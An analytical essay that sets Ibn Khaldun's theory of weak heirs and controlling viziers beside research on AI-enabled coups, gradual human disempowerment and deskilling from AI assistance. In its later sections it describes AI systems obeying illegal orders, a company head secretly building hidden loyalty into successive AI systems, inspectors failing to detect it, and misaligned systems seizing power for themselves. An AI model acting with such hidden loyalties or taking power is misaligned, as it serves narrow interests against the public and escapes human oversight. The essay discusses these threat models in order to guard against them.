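Ibn Khaldun writes in *The Muqaddimah* that "by himself, the ruler is weak." A ruler needs people to fight for him, write his letters, keep his accounts, advise him and keep petitioners from crowding him. Ibn Khaldun thought the best helpers were relatives, people who grew up with the ruler and families long attached to the dynasty, because they work with him in the same spirit.

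A ruler who has shut out his kinsmen turns to clients. The family's oldest clients grew up with him and knew his elders, so in time they become as overbearing as his relatives, and he replaces them with newcomers.

The greatest danger comes when a child or a weak member of the family inherits the throne. A guardian, often one of the father's viziers, governs on the heir's behalf and at first seems to be protecting his position. The guardian keeps the heir away from his people, gives him every pleasure, and teaches him that a ruler's share of power is to sit on the throne, shake hands and be called Sire. The heir comes to believe that the army, the finances and the frontiers are the guardian's business. Eventually the guardian has all the real power and keeps it for his own children.

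Such a minister avoids royal titles and acts from "behind the curtain", since the royal family's claim to rule is still stronger than his. In Muslim Spain, the man who controlled the later Umayyad caliphs used the title of doorkeeper, which had belonged to the official who stood between the caliph and everyone else. A secluded ruler may realise what has happened and kill or dismiss his minister, but Ibn Khaldun says this is very rare, because princes who grew up in luxury do not want to lead.

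### Ruling without supporters

Ibn Khaldun thought that even a dynasty that people obey out of habit needs clients or hired soldiers to do its fighting. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this need for people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a leader could replace these people with machines loyal only to him.

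Davidson and colleagues were writing about AI far more capable than any that then existed. They estimated that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. They did not expect the copies to be loyal to a leader by default. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who had helped him.

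Ibn Khaldun's premise that power requires a cohesive group combines two claims: a ruler needs more force than his rivals have, and he can get it only from people who feel some solidarity with him or with one another. A ruler with machines that reliably obeyed him would still need more force than his rivals, but he could get it without that solidarity. It would also be much easier for him to exclude his own people from power. The Almohad caliph Abd al-Mu'min had to placate the chiefs he pushed aside because he still needed their men. A ruler with a robot army would not need to placate anyone, so he would probably exclude his companions sooner and more completely.

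Some people would still need to trust one another. Until machines can do every job, a leader would depend on the engineers and officers who run the machines. If five people jointly controlled the machines, each would have to worry that another might take sole control. Heirs would have the same problem. The Almohad princes had to recruit armies before they could fight over the throne, but a prince who gained command of the machines would have the whole army at once. AI would therefore reduce the group that needs cohesion to the few people with access to the controls, and a quarrel among them could end very quickly.

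Developers could also try to build AI that refuses to help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to see themselves as some of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically required. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If this training worked, a ruler would again need willing followers, many of them AI systems. But Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems often know less about a situation than people do and are easier to fool, so a ruler might convince them that an illegal order was lawful. The ruler could also choose a system whose developers had not trained it to refuse.

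### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to seize power. It holds that states and economies have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. Governments that depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service had reason to educate them and give them political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of the wealth and staffed the police, many more governments could ignore their citizens too. Firms and states that kept people in charge would tend to lose out to competitors that did not.

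Politicians at the top would lose influence too. They might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. People would remain "nominally" sovereign, much like Ibn Khaldun's secluded ruler, although no vizier would have planned their loss of power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose power because nobody needs their work any more. Unlike softening, this could happen to people who are as brave and able as their grandparents. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a pressure that would reduce ability. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and employers have less reason to train them. Skills could then decline before AI is ready to do the work.

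Their case rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and they say researchers still need ways to measure how much influence people are losing. Loss of skill is easier to study, because researchers can take the AI away and see how well people perform without it.

### What happens to people who rely on AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that endoscopists in Poland found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without AI after it had become routine. The study covered 1,443 procedures and was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez (2026) reviews the study in *Augmentation or erosion?* and treats the loss of skill as a "signal" that needs further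 testing.

The table compares how well people worked without AI in this study and two later ones.

| People tested | What they had to do | No earlier AI use | After using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 endoscopists in Poland | Find at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists in Norway | Find a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists in Norway | Find a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |
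| Online participants, first experiment | Solve fraction problems | 74% | 57% |
| Online participants, second experiment | Solve fraction problems | 77% | 71% |

The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. After adjustment for differences between patients, unaided performance did not change significantly in either group. Six doctors found polyps less often afterwards, five more often, and two about as often as before.

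The trial is reassuring, but its margin of error still allows for a real fall of about five percentage points in each group. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Rulers served by AI would be more like the Polish doctors, since they would go on using it.

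The fraction problems come from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, some participants worked through twelve problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of these, compared with 11 per cent for those who had worked alone.

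This first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could stay in the study by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

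Skipping is the result most relevant to Ibn Khaldun's claim that conquerors stop striving, because it measures whether people try, not just whether they succeed. Some people in these experiments seem to have become less willing to try after about ten minutes of easy answers. But they were paid the same however well they did, and an heir might try harder if his throne were at stake.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. People who worked more out for themselves improved more. Performance with AI also overstated how well people later did without it. An heir might therefore seem competent until he lost his AI, just as Ibn Khaldun's third generation seems able to fight until someone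 attacks it.

AI doesn't always have this effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help left high-school students worse at mathematics, but an AI tutor designed to support their learning avoided most of the harm. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI from the start did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, the doctors who trained with AI are the closest match in this research to Ibn Khaldun's heirs, who never knew the founders' way of life.

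A ruling family could therefore have AI teach its children instead of doing everything for them. It would have to choose to use it this way, because current assistants, according to Liu and colleagues, are built to give instant and complete answers. Such help could unintentionally have much the same effect as the vizier's deliberate efforts to keep the young ruler ignorant.

These studies all concern narrow skills, over periods from a few minutes to a few years. None measured courage or solidarity, or followed the users' children.

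### Would weak heirs matter?

In Ibn Khaldun's theory, a weak heir loses power to his kinsmen or his vizier. An AI system whose only goal was to serve the dynasty would not try to take his power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI officials would not build their own power bases if people managed to control the AI. A capable AI administration might also limit the damage a foolish ruler could do, as Parliament seems to have done in England after 1600. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, although other countries might prevent this if the leaders controlled only one state.

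AI systems loyal to a dynasty could serve its founder's aims or obey its current head. If the founder had fixed the systems' goals for good, they could ignore a foolish great-grandson. The founder's aims would survive, but the great-grandson would have no more power than the later Abbasid caliphs. If the systems obeyed whoever held the throne, he would have real power, and they would carry out his worst orders as faithfully as his best. The army would always obey him, so his kinsmen could not depose him if he grew soft, and his softness would be more dangerous to everyone else.

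A weak heir might also fail to notice that his AI servants were working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself. Those systems would build the same hidden loyalty into their successors, some of which might eventually run the army. Inspectors might detect this, but they could have weaker AI than the company or too little access to its models. An heir who did not understand the inspections would have to trust the inspectors, who might also be AI systems.

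The systems might also be misaligned and serve no human at all. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup carried out with such systems might succeed only until the systems took power for themselves. A comment about *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong adds that people who seize power this way have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. A ruler who got rid of his human supporters would also lose the people who could have warned or defended him.

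Medical trials suggest that even trained people find AI hard to supervise. Sánchez describes one in which doctors scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of its good advice. In another trial, wrong advice from an AI misled doctors even though they had been trained in how such systems work. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the doctors worked on written cases rather than real patients. But they had years of practice at the task, and an heir who had never governed without AI would presumably be a worse judge of its advice.

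Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. This could protect an heir as well as his subjects, because the heir could use one supplier's systems to check another's. But he would have to give up sole command, and Ibn Khaldun thought rulers shared power only while others were strong enough to insist on it.
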